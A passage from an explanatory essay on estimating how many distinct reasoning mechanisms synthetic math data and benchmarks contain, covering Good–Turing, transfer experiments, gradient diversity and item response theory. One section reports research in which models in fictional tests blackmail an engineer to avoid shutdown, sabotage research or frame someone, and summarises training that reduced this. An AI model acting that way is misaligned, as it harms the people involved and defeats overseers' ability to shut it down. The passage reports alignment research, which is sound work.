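The estimate works because 12 of the 200 items have a mechanism that appears in none of the other 199. Each item was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last item would show a new mechanism was 12 in 200. Strictly, this is an estimate for the 200th item rather than the 201st, but the difference is negligible. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing came up with the idea while working on the Enigma code. I. J. Good published it in 1953, but later forgot Turing's simple explanation of why it works.

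The *Chao1* estimate gives the total number of mechanisms. It also uses $f_2$, the number that occur twice:

$$\hat S=S_{\text{obs}}+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=31+\frac{12^2}{2\times 6}=43$$

The estimate of unseen mechanisms comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Suppose that mechanism $i$ occurs $\lambda_i$ times on average in a sample of this size, and that the counts follow the Poisson distribution, the usual one for rare events. The expected number of unseen mechanisms is then $\sum e^{-\lambda_i}$, the expected number of one-offs (mechanisms seen once) is $\sum\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}$, and twice the expected number of pairs (mechanisms seen twice) is $\sum\lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}$. By the inequality, the square of the second sum is at most the product of the other two. The expected number of unseen mechanisms is therefore at least the square of the expected number of one-offs divided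 by twice the expected number of pairs.

This is why the estimate means 43 or more. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to collections of music, points out that the method doesn't require knowing how common each kind is. But a generator could have hundreds of mechanisms that each appear once in a million items, and a sample of 200 would not reveal them.

McCabe and colleagues give another formula, which divides the number of observed classes by the Good–Turing estimate of the share of the output they cover. Here that would be 31 divided by 0.94, or about 33 mechanisms. This estimate is accurate only if unseen mechanisms are as common, on average, as the observed ones. They are usually rarer, so 33 is probably too low. The remaining 6% of the output could contain 12 unseen mechanisms, for example, if each accounted for about 0.5% of the items.

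A developer may care more about how many new mechanisms another batch would add. For a batch $t$ times the size of the original sample, the Good–Toulmin estimate is $f_1t-f_2t^2+f_3t^3-\dots$, where $f_3$ counts the mechanisms that occur three times. For 50 more items, $t$ is 0.25 and the estimate is between two and three new mechanisms. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) warns that the estimate can become unstable when the new batch is larger than the original sample.

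These figures are rough. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around the 6% runs from about 1% to 11%. Still, some evidence suggests that allowing for unseen classes helps with the output of language models. McCabe and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and estimated their entropy, the quantity behind the Vendi score. A Good–Turing correction brought the ten-answer estimate closer, on average, to an estimate from 100 answers for all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

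### When the estimates apply

Good–Turing assumes that the items are independent draws from one fixed source. A generator that has access to its earlier items and avoids repeating them breaks this assumption, and items that appear only once become more common than they would be with independent draws. The strategies in *Beyond Accuracy* have this problem because the researchers requested several different ones in each run. Comparing whole runs, as they did, avoids it.

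Changing the seeds or the prompt also changes the source. *Forking* (2026) states the Good–Turing result for a single fixed context and notes that pooling several contexts needs a further assumption about how they arise. If half of the 200 items came from algebra seeds and half from geometry seeds, the 6% would apply to more items from the same mixture but not to a batch from probability seeds.

"Unseen" here also means absent from the sample, not from the seeds. All 31 mechanisms could already be in the seed set. Estimating how often the generator goes beyond its seeds requires labelling the seeds with the same codebook and counting the generated items whose labels don't occur among the seeds.

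Labelling errors are the greatest danger, because both estimates depend heavily on mechanisms that occur only once. Suppose a labeller takes ten of the 200 items, all with common mechanisms, and gives each its own label because of an unusual setting, such as "two kinds, two totals, with theatre tickets". The sample now seems to have 41 mechanisms, 22 of which occur once. Good–Turing rises from 6% to 11%, and Chao1 nearly doubles, from 43 to 81.

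A careless judge creates too many groups, as Lee and colleagues found with their first prompts, and this inflates the estimates. Labels that are too broad lower them. If the codebook has only "algebra" and "counting", probably no label will appear just once, and Good–Turing will give a zero chance of anything new. Merging when unsure also lowers the estimates, so anyone who follows that rule should report it.

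One-offs are quick to check. A person can compare the 12 in the example with the full list of labels in an afternoon. Reporting the estimates under both broad and narrow labels also helps. If one generator looks more varied than another under both, the conclusion doesn't depend on how finely the labels divide the mechanisms.

### Mechanisms missing from the list

If a judge has to choose from a fixed list, it can't report a mechanism that nobody has named. It will give a new item the closest available label, so the item will look like a restatement. The count can never exceed the length of the list, so a Chao1 estimate would depend more on the list than on the generator. This is a particular problem where people keep inventing new mechanisms, as they do with attack tactics in red-teaming.

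Labelling schemes usually handle mechanisms missing from their list with an extra label for "none of these". The AI coders in *Beyond Accuracy* could mark a solution as novel, and after human review the researchers accepted 50 valid strategies that were missing from the human list. One problem asks for the probability that someone who steps left or right at random reaches position 4 within eight steps. A model solved it with the reflection principle, which pairs each path that reaches 4 and falls back with a mirror-image path that ends beyond it. None of the collected human solutions had used this method, but it is standard in textbooks, so a "none of these" label doesn't show that a strategy is new to mathematics.

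People need to review these items because judges disagree about them. On a problem about sets in which no two members add up to a third, GPT-5.4 marked one solution as novel, while Gemini matched it to an existing strategy. The human coders ruled it novel, partly because it showed more mathematical creativity than the existing strategy. That seems a doubtful reason, since their codebook defines a strategy by its decisive move. A better ruling would name the new move and add it to the codebook.

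The review also affects the estimates. Suppose another eight items in the example had the label "none of these". Counting them as one mechanism gives a Chao1 estimate of 44, while counting them as eight one-offs gives 72. *UCS* (2026), a method for choosing examples to put in a prompt, sorts examples automatically and can leave out those that fit no group before making its estimate. This prevents false one-offs but also removes any real ones. Reading the eight items, grouping those that share a mechanism and naming each group is slower but keeps any real one-offs. The labellers then have to recheck the earlier items, because some may fit a new label better than the one they got.

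A judge may also underuse the open label. To test this, a developer can delete a known mechanism from the list, say the one for C, and give the judge ten items that need it. If the judge files most of them under "two kinds, two totals" because they mention heads and legs, it would probably also mislabel items that need a mechanism nobody has named yet.

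## Checking training items by what a model learns from them

Labels and descriptions record what a reader thinks an item requires. When the items are training data, a developer can also test what a model learns from them. If new items require a mechanism that the seeds lack, training on them should help the model solve other problems that require it, while training on restatements of the seeds should not.

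Suppose the seeds all resemble A, and a generator has written 500 items that supposedly use the reasoning in C. The developer trains one copy of a model on the seeds plus these 500 items, and another copy on the seeds plus 500 restatements of A. Both copies attempt problems that need C's reasoning, in settings that appear in neither training set. If the first copy does better, it learned something from the new items that the restatements didn't teach. The second copy serves as a control, because almost any training on worked solutions changes how a model lays out its answers, and that alone can raise its score.

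This tests a batch rather than a single item, since one problem in 500 hardly changes a model. It still needs labels, because someone has to choose held-out problems that really need the mechanism, but it also checks whether the labels predict anything.

### Same method or same topic

*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on this question. The experiment crossed two topics, probability and combinatorics, with two methods. *Double counting* means counting the same collection in two ways. If each of 12 people at a party shakes hands with five others, adding up everyone's handshakes gives 60, but this counts each handshake twice, so there were 30. *Invariant reasoning* means finding a quantity that no permitted step can change. If a player keeps replacing two numbers on a board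 with their sum, the total stays the same, so the last number left equals the starting total.

Each of the four combinations had 500 model-written problems with worked solutions. To check the labels, Goudarzi and colleagues had the generator solve every problem eight more times without telling it which method to use. They kept a problem only if three other models agreed on which method these solutions used. This selects problems for which the intended method is the natural one, at least for that generator.

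They then held out each cell in turn. For example, when the target was probability problems with invariants, they trained one copy of a model on combinatorics problems with invariants (same method, different topic) and another on probability problems with double counting (same topic, different method). Each copy trained on 450 problems, then answered all 500 in the target cell. With five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training, unrelated to seed items), this took 60 training runs.

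Training on the same method gave higher accuracy in all 20 pairings of model and target, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, ranging from 8.2 for Gemma to 16.2 for Qwen. A second experiment with 800 problems crossed number theory and geometry with two other methods, pigeonhole reasoning (which C requires) and complement reasoning (counting the cases that don't qualify and subtracting them from the total). Training on the same method again gave higher accuracy in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 14.3 points. The table gives the accuracy on each target, averaged over the five models.

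| Held-out problems | Before training | After same topic, other method | After same method, other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, invariants | 7.9% | 8.8% | 20.7% |
| Probability, double counting | 10.4% | 14.2% | 19.8% |
| Combinatorics, invariants | 6.3% | 9.5% | 29.0% |
| Combinatorics, double counting | 5.8% | 5.8% | 12.0% |
| Number theory, complement | 7.8% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| Number theory, pigeonhole | 10.3% | 8.5% | 29.2% |
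| Geometry, complement | 5.8% | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| Geometry, pigeonhole | 13.5% | 10.0% | 38.9% |

An embedding filter would have wrongly ranked same-topic training problems as closer to the target problems than same-method ones. In the first experiment, the average cosine similarity between a target problem and its nearest training problem was 0.739 when the two shared a topic and 0.705 when they shared a method. In the second, the figures were 0.727 and 0.544. Same-topic problems also had more words in common with the targets in both experiments.

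In a smaller check with one random seed, going from 150 to 450 training problems raised the average gain of same-method training from 9.7 to 13.3 points, while the gain of same-topic training stayed at about two. Same-method training also kept its lead when Goudarzi and colleagues updated all of a model's weights, instead of only the small set of added weights they trained in the main runs. The lead averaged 11.1 points over four models, while the fifth, Mistral, failed to train properly.

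### What the rotation controls

One cell might simply have better solutions than the others, and a model trained on it would then do better on everything. The rotation deals with this. Goudarzi and colleagues write the accuracy on target $\tau$ after training on source $\sigma$ as

$$A(\sigma\to\tau)=\mu+u_\sigma+v_\tau+w_{\sigma,\tau}$$

where $\mu$ is a constant, $u_\sigma$ is the general quality of the source, $v_\tau$ is how easy the target is, and $w_{\sigma,\tau}$ is whatever depends on the particular pair. Both copies face the same target, so $v_\tau$ cancels in each comparison. Each source also serves once as the same-method source and once as the same-topic source. If the combinatorics problems with double counting were good enough to add five points everywhere, they would add five points to the same-method lead on one target and take five off on another. The average would not move.

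Results for single targets lack this protection. In the second experiment, the lead averaged about 25 points on pigeonhole targets and only about 4 on complement targets. A general method effect of 14 points would produce this pattern if the pigeonhole data were also 10 points better for any purpose. So would a pigeonhole recipe that carries over to new topics unusually well, combined with a small effect for complement reasoning. The average of 14.3 is valid either way, but it is not a good forecast for an untested method.

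The rotation also doesn't change $w_{\sigma,\tau}$, and that term contains more than the method. The similarity figures cover only problem statements, so the worked solutions for one method may still share stock phrases or a formula across topics. Many problems like C have an answer one greater than a product, and a model could learn to produce such a number without following the argument. Goudarzi and colleagues graded only final answers, and they acknowledge that this doesn't identify how the transfer works. The wording argument is also weaker for combinatorics with invariants than the averages suggest. The nearest problem outside that cell had the same method slightly more often than the same topic (53% against 47%), and the cell had the largest lead in the first experiment.

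Even so, 40 wins out of 40 is strong evidence that method labels capture something that affects what a model learns, and that topic labels capture less of it. The result gives little evidence about how narrow the labels should be. "Invariant reasoning" covers many arguments, and two problems in that cell may have much less in common than A and D.

### Mechanisms that the training data lack

The proposed test assumes that models don't learn a mechanism from data that lack it. Other experiments suggest that models rarely do. In *MatheMagic*, a 2025 benchmark of altered arithmetic rules, researchers fine-tuned a model on eight alterations and tested it on a ninth. Accuracy fell by 25.5% when one alteration was held out and rose by only 0.4% when another was. Training on a single alteration made the model worse at all the others.

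*OMEGA* (2025) separates three kinds of held-out mathematics problem. After reinforcement learning, models improved substantially on harder problems from families they had trained on, modestly on problems that combine strategies learned separately, and hardly at all on problems that need a different kind of solution. The second result suggests that a model trained on A's reasoning and on C's may still struggle to combine them in the farm problem about being sure of a rabbit.

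A large gain on a held-out mechanism is therefore decent evidence that the training items contained that mechanism, but a gain of a few points isn't, because four of Goudarzi and colleagues' models gained that much from the wrong method.

Neither experiment includes disguised paraphrases as such. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*. They had a model rewrite problems from GSM8K, which has about 7,400 school mathematics problems for training, and built seven synthetic sets of roughly equal size. The sets ranged from about seven original problems, or seeds, with 999 rewrites each to about 740 seeds with nine each. The prompt encouraged new names and contexts, so a problem about selling hair clips in April and May could become one about selling gum in September and October. When they trained a small model on each set, scores on GSM8K's test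 questions rose with the number of seeds. Training on one rewrite of every training problem produced a better model than training on the originals. So restatement isn't harmful in itself, but for sets of similar size, using more seeds worked better than rewriting each seed more times.

Their diversity score, which uses ordinary embeddings, had a correlation of 0.973 with accuracy over the seven sets. This correlation could arise even if embeddings miss the mechanism. A set with fewer seeds has fewer subjects as well as fewer methods, so a measure that tracks only subjects would fall too. The score also compares each set with a reference built from all the seeds, which someone searching for unknown mechanisms doesn't have.

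### Comparing gradients

Training dozens of models to check one dataset is slow. A cheaper approach asks how each item *would* change a model. During training, a program computes the *loss* on an item, which is high when the model gives the worked solution a low probability. The *gradient* of the loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. Training moves the weights a small step $\eta$ against the gradient. To a first approximation, a step on item $z$ therefore lowers the loss on another item $z'$ by

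$$\eta\,\nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\ell(z')$$

Training on one item improves the model's performance on the other if their gradients point the same way, and has no effect on it if the gradients are at right angles.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, turn this into a diversity measure called G-Vendi. It takes three steps:

1. A small proxy model with half a billion parameters reads each problem and its solution, and a program computes the gradient of the loss and scales it to length one. The proxy needs no training of its own.
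2. The program multiplies each gradient by a random matrix of plus and minus ones, which shrinks it from about half a billion numbers to 1,024. With suitable scaling, such a projection nearly preserves the dot products between gradients.
3. The program puts the dot products into the similarity table of the Vendi score.

If the gradients of A, B and D were identical and C's were at right angles to them, G-Vendi would be 1.75, the same as with perfect mechanism labels. Real gradients don't separate this cleanly, but they seem to group problems roughly by mechanism. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, Jenny has six Pokémon cards, Orlando has two more than Jenny, Richard has three times as many as Orlando, and the question asks for the total. The nearest problem by embedding is also about collecting Pokémon cards, but the nearest by gradient is about four people with lemons and needs a similar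 chain of comparisons. One likely reason is that the loss covers the solution and not the problem statement, so the gradient depends most directly on the steps the model must learn to write.

To test the measure, Jung and colleagues generated 1.5 million mathematics problems with one procedure and drew many subsets of fixed sizes, some deliberately varied and some deliberately narrow. They trained a billion-parameter model on each subset and scored it on seven benchmarks unlike the seed data. With 100,000 problems per subset, the rank correlation between G-Vendi and the benchmark scores was 0.90. The correlation was 0.75 for the Vendi score on embeddings, even though the embedding model was 14 times the size of the proxy. It was also 0.75 for average embedding distance, and 0.74 for the entropy of two-word runs.

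The closest competitor was *skill-set entropy*, at 0.81. A model labels each problem with all the skills it requires, using a list of mathematical skills that GPT-4 had extracted from the two seed datasets. The entropy is high when a subset's problems are spread evenly over many skills. This resembles counting labels from a codebook, and unlike G-Vendi it shows a developer which skills are missing. The comparison may be slightly unfair to skill-set entropy because Jung and colleagues chose the varied and narrow subsets by their gradients and embeddings, so the subsets may have covered a wider range on those measures than on skills.

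### Many personas, few problems

G-Vendi and embeddings gave sharply different results in one experiment. Jung and colleagues generated two sets of 100,000 problems by giving a model example problems, called seeds, and a persona. One set used 10,000 seeds and 100 personas, and the other used 100 seeds and 10,000 personas. The second set should contain many disguised paraphrases, because each seed has to supply about a thousand problems. The table compares samples of 10,000 problems, except in the last row.

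| | 10,000 seeds, 100 personas | 100 seeds, 10,000 personas |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi score on embeddings | 22.0 | 24.5 |
| G-Vendi | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Score on unfamiliar benchmarks | 54.8 | 38.2 |
| The same, with 50,000 problems | 63.5 | 42.1 |

The set with more personas had a higher embedding Vendi score, but a model learned far less from it, even less from 50,000 of its problems than from 10,000 in the other set. A developer who used embedding Vendi to choose between the two would have picked the wrong one, though at 50,000 problems the scores were almost level (30.8 and 31.2). This also suggests that, with few seeds, personas mostly varied the people who bring the problems rather than the problems themselves.

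Jung and colleagues warn that G-Vendi correlates with performance only when data quality is controlled, so it can't rank two datasets from different sources. Wrong solutions could raise the score by pushing a model in many directions, much as shuffled words raise distinct-n. G-Vendi also needs a solution for every problem.

To filter single items, they sort existing problems into clusters by gradient and accept a new problem only if it falls in one of the smaller clusters. Scoring each item for usefulness and keeping the best would instead let in a hundred restatements of one useful problem, although the model gains little from the last ninety. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, show that the difference matters in practice. They built groups of synthetic items with almost identical average scores, then trained a model with and without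 each group. The groups' effects on the model varied much more widely than their average scores. Choosing groups by their measured effect produced better models than choosing by individual scores, though the improvement on reasoning tasks was only one or two percentage points.

### Training on cases or on reasons

The same question arises when a developer trains a model to behave well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model finds out that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it can blackmail him. In two others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

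The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then had the model write responses under extra instructions to discuss its values and its reasons for refusing, and removed those instructions before training. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

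But training on dilemmas like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. One would expect this from restatements, which improve behaviour on the cases they restate and little else. In another dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model answers carefully, in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. These items look very different from the test, in which the model itself must act, using software tools. Yet 3 million tokens of advice lowered misbehaviour on the test as much as some 85 million tokens of dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of the broader audit.

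Training on material about principles also improved behavior in test dilemmas that the material didn't target. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably, and a large, carefully built set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

A test score is weaker evidence about a model that has trained on dilemmas similar to the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues add that two production models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, had trained on similar dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly the same on the test as Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them, but it misbehaved much more often in situations far from the training dilemmas.

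### Why a transfer result can mislead

The most obvious drawback is the amount of training required. Goudarzi and colleagues needed 60 runs to compare two relationships in one set of four cells, and Jung and colleagues trained more than 300 models. Using fewer runs is risky because results can vary with the random seed. In the second transfer experiment, Gemma's average lead was 10.6 points with one seed and 15.1 with another. The published confidence intervals don't include this variation, since they reflect only the choice of test problems.

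Gradients can reduce the amount of testing needed. Jiao and Xiong used them to decide which groups needed a full test, reasoning that individual scores are most misleading when the gradients within a group vary. Testing the 20% of groups with the most varied gradients recovered 75% of the best groups, compared with 20% when they chose groups at random. Computing gradients for only a tenth of each group's items still recovered 69%.

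Using a smaller model also saves compute, but it can give the wrong answer. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a web dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original gave better results at one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher one. A developer could conclude that duplicates help or hurt depending on a setting unrelated to the data. The paper proposes using a tiny learning rate, at which the first-order gradient term above determines the ranking. With it, a small model's ranking of 23 datasets correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from a larger, carefully tuned model. These were pretraining datasets, so the method may work less well for a few hundred fine-tuning problems.

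The result also depends on which model is trained. Before training, Qwen already solved 65.5% of the geometry problems with pigeonhole reasoning. Training on the same method in number theory lowered this to 61.8%, while training on the same topic lowered it to 36.7%. The difference between the two copies shows that the number theory problems held something relevant, which someone who looked only for an improvement would miss. A model gains nothing from new items that use C's reasoning if it has already mastered that reasoning or is too weak to learn it. It therefore helps to train a third copy on problems known to need C's reasoning. If that copy doesn't improve either, the test can't detect the mechanism in that model.

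G-Vendi seems less sensitive to this. Its correlation with performance stayed at about 0.9 when Jung and colleagues swapped the proxy for a model from another family, though it fell to 0.77 with a proxy that had no instruction training. They also found that more varied sets produced better results in three student models, but they tested only five sets.

Transfer also depends on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) finds that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning carry their gains into other subjects much better than models trained to imitate worked solutions, which often get worse at those subjects. The same items could therefore pass a transfer test under one training method and fail it under the other.

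The hardest problem is that items can help for reasons other than novelty. A harder restatement may teach more than an easy one, and a clear solution more than a muddled one. Kutasov and colleagues' advice data show how much the answers can matter. In the last step of their procedure, a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Misbehaviour after training was about 1% with that step and 19% without it, although the users' dilemmas were the same. Their comparison of 15% with 3% also kept the kind of dilemma fixed and changed the answers. Someone who used these results to judge the novelty of the dilemmas would have reached opposite conclusions about nearly identical sets.

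A fair test therefore needs one model to write the solutions for both the new items and the restatements, with the same prompt and checks, and the two sets of problems should be similarly difficult. Difficulty is awkward to match, since a new method is often hard because the model hasn't learned it. Developers can at least match solutions by length and number of steps, or compare items within bands of difficulty. Rotating the sources, as Goudarzi and colleagues did, cancels general differences in quality that the matching misses, if there are enough labelled problems to fill every cell.

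## Checking test items by how models answer them

Giving a test question and the seeds to many models, then comparing which models get each one right, is a faster way to find out what the question contains than training a model. If a seed A and a new question B share a mechanism, a model that fails A will usually fail B too. But strong models do better than weak ones on almost everything, so the comparison has to be among models of similar ability. Suppose 70% of such models solve A and 70% solve B. If the two successes were unrelated, 49% would solve both and 9% neither. If a single skill decided both, 70% would solve both and 30% neither. The closer the results are to the second pattern, the better the evidence that B tests only what A already tests.

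### Measuring local dependence

Two items are *locally independent* if, among test-takers of equal ability, success on one gives no information about success on the other. Otherwise, they show *local dependence*. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) lists paraphrases, duplicates, shared passages and items that reward the same narrow trick as common causes. Local dependence arises whenever both items depend on something besides general ability, even if the model doesn't remember one item while answering the next.

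The estimate starts from a table with a row per model and a column per item, where 1 means a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

1. Fit a formula that predicts each entry from the model's overall ability $\theta_m$ and the item's easiness $\beta_i$. A common choice is
$$P(Y_{mi}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i\theta_m+\beta_i)}}$$
where $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones.
2. Subtract the prediction from each entry. A model with an 80% chance of solving A gets a residual of 0.2 if it succeeds and −0.8 if it fails.
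3. For each pair of items, compute the correlation between their residuals over all the models. This is Yen's $Q_3$, which is close to zero for locally independent items in a long test.

Analysts often treat $Q_3$ values above 0.2 or 0.3 as a warning. With 100 models, though, $Q_3$ has a standard error of about 0.1. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) sets the cut-off by simulating data with no local dependence and taking the value that 5% of the simulated pairs exceed. A test of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, so this rule would flag about 25,000 pairs even if every item were independent. It is therefore better to test only the pairs that a judge or an embedding search has already picked out.

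A test can also contain many restatements even when only a small share of its item pairs are dependent. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) finds an average $Q_3$ near zero on several common benchmarks, with only about 1% of pairs above 0.2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge, and concludes that local independence holds reasonably well. But if 1,000 items formed 100 families of ten restatements each, only 4,500 of the pairs, or 0.9%, would lie within a family. A figure of 1% could therefore occur even if every item had nine paraphrases, so it matters whether the dependent pairs form clusters.

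*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a formula that could help find such clusters. It gives every model and every item a position on a map, and a model does better on nearby items than its ability alone would predict. Items on which the same models do better than predicted tend to lie close together, so they may belong to the same family.

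### From correlation to precision

Once the families are known, the *intraclass correlation* $\rho$ summarises how strongly their items go together. It is the share of the variance in the answers that lies between families:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{Var}_{\text{between}}}{\text{Var}_{\text{between}}+\text{Var}_{\text{within}}}$$

If a model gets either all or none of each family's items right, $\rho$ is 1. If the families make no difference, it is 0. For families of equal size $m$, a standard estimate from one row of the table is

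$$\hat\rho=\frac{MS_B-MS_W}{MS_B+(m-1)\,MS_W}$$

where $MS_B$ is $m$ times the variance of the family averages and $MS_W$ is the average variance within families. Suppose a model answers four families of five items and gets 5, 5, 3 and 1 right. Then $MS_B$ is 0.733, $MS_W$ is 0.125, and the estimate is 0.49. If it had got 4, 4, 3 and 3 right, with the same total, the estimate would be negative, which counts as zero. Four families are far too few in practice. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 groups for reliable standard errors with grouped data.

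This estimate also reflects differences in difficulty. A family of five easy problems with five different methods would raise it, because a good model gets them all right. Those differences should count when calculating a score's precision, since another sample of families might have included fewer easy ones. $Q_3$ is better evidence of a shared mechanism because it removes each item's difficulty first.

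The grouping multiplies the variance of a score by the *design effect*, $1+(m-1)\rho$. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective number, as in the survey formula from the first section. The table shows the effect on a score of 70% on 1,000 items in 100 families of ten.

| Correlation within families | Design effect | Effective number of items | Standard error, in points |
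|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 4.6 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval is about 6.7 points either side of the score. A developer who calculated it from the raw item count would report 2.8 points. Writing more restatements barely helps. Doubling every family to 20 items, for a total of 2,000, raises the effective number of items only from 182 to 190, and further restatements could never raise it above 200. Adding 100 new families of ten instead would double it to 364.

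Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that uses the known groups directly, without estimating $\rho$ or assuming equal sizes. For a large test it comes to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2},\qquad D_c=\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\bar s$ is the average score, and $D_c$ is the sum of the differences between the scores in group $c$ and that average. If those scores mostly fall on the same side of the average, $D_c$ is far from zero and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

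Questions that a program generates from templates can have the same problem. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) turns 118 expert rules for maintaining industrial equipment into a benchmark in which a model reads which sensor conditions have occurred and picks the right repair or inspection. One type of question accounts for 5,180 items, or about 44 per rule. Treating rules instead of questions as the units made the confidence intervals 3.2 times as wide, which implies a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample size of about 500 questions.

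They also report an intraclass correlation of 0.896, which would leave only about 130 effective items. That estimate seems too low, because with a correlation that high, models would get nearly all or nearly none of a rule's questions right, and they got exactly all or none right in only 7.3% of cases. Either way, the benchmark has far fewer effective items than questions. Treating questions as independent gave a p-value of 0.15 for the gap between the top two models, while treating rules as the units gave 0.51.

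Comparisons between two models often lose less precision, because both answer the same items and much of the shared difficulty cancels out. The loss then depends on whether the differences between their answers are correlated within families. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated this correlation for nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, using its 14 subjects as the groups. The median correlation was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, that still gave a design effect of 1.9. One pair had a design effect of 31.5, because the gap between the two models came mostly from particular subjects.

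### When a new surface changes the difficulty

A new surface can make an item harder, although the discussion so far treats restatements as interchangeable. Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, using Luxembourg's national school monitoring. They wrote 48 templates for picture-based mathematics problems and used them to generate 612 items for 35,058 pupils in grades 1, 3 and 5. Each template had features that should affect difficulty (radicals) and features that should not (incidentals). In one template, children put objects in order of size. Sorting from largest to smallest should be harder than the reverse, but the choice of objects should make no difference.

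For each template, the researchers first estimated a separate difficulty for every item. They then tested whether the data fitted about as well when items with the same radicals shared one difficulty. If the fit was noticeably worse, they also took context into account. In number problems, context significantly affected difficulty for six of the seven templates tested in grade 1 and seven of eight in grade 3, but only two of eight in grade 5. In problems about space and shape, it affected difficulty for half the templates in grade 1 and a quarter in grade 5.

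By the end, about 80% of the number items and 54% of the shape items fitted into groups with a common difficulty, and the others each needed their own difficulty value. (The paper's figures of 82% and 65% are averages over templates.) Sonnleitner and colleagues found no pattern among the contexts that caused trouble, so a designer could hardly have predicted them. Some contexts were also harder specifically for pupils from migrant families, whatever language they spoke at home.

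A change in difficulty is therefore poor evidence of a new mechanism, at least among young children. Difficulty can also change without changing who succeeds. An unfamiliar picture may lower every child's score by a few points while the same children still do best. The study compared average difficulties, not whether a given child passed both versions. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) shows something similar for models. Changing programs without changing what they do lowered the agents' success in 13 of 16 combinations of model, software set-up and benchmark, but the ranking of the models did not change in three of four comparisons.

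Statisticians allow for such differences by giving each generated item a difficulty of its own that varies around the family's:

$$b_i=\mu_{f(i)}+u_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

Here $\mu_{f(i)}$ is the average difficulty of the item's family, and $\tau$ measures how much surface details affect difficulty. If $\tau$ is small, a developer can predict how hard a new restatement will be without testing it. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (2026) treats the incidentals, like the test-takers, as a sample. This makes sense for generated items because the generator could have chosen many settings besides the farm and the theatre.

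### Removing redundant items before anyone answers

Collecting answers takes time, especially from people, so some test designers look for redundant items first. *Prompt Engineering for Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics* (Russell-Lasalandra and Golino, 2026) describes AI-GENIE, a procedure for personality questionnaires, whose items are statements such as "I am someone who is compassionate". A language model writes at least 60 items for a trait, and a program embeds them and links related items in a network. Two items are redundant if they have nearly the same links, with similar strengths, to the rest of the network. In each redundant group, the program keeps only the item that overlaps least with the others, and it repeats this until no redundant groups remain. It then rebuilds the network from many resampled versions of the data and drops items that keep moving from one cluster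 to another.

The procedure can remove most of a set. With a simple prompt and little randomness, GPT-5.1 wrote pools in which 41 items, or about 68%, were redundant. Across all randomness settings, this prompt produced an average of 35.9 redundant items. The average fell to 2.3 when the prompt included examples, an expert role and a list of the items written so far, with an instruction not to repeat or rephrase them. The examples and the role had little effect without the list.

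But AI-GENIE works from embeddings, not answers. This is reasonable for personality items, where a statement's meaning is most of what it measures. For mathematics problems, it would share the weakness of other embedding measures and could keep both A and D. Telling a model not to rephrase its earlier items might make this worse, because the model could comply by finding new settings for the same problems. Once enough models have answered the items, a developer could build the same kind of network from their answers.

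### Edits that keep the method and edits that break it

Another approach is to edit a problem in a known way and see which models still solve it. An early example is GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), which turned school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, so the same steps solve every version. A benchmark like this shows whether a model can handle a restatement, but it offers no comparison with problems that need a new method.

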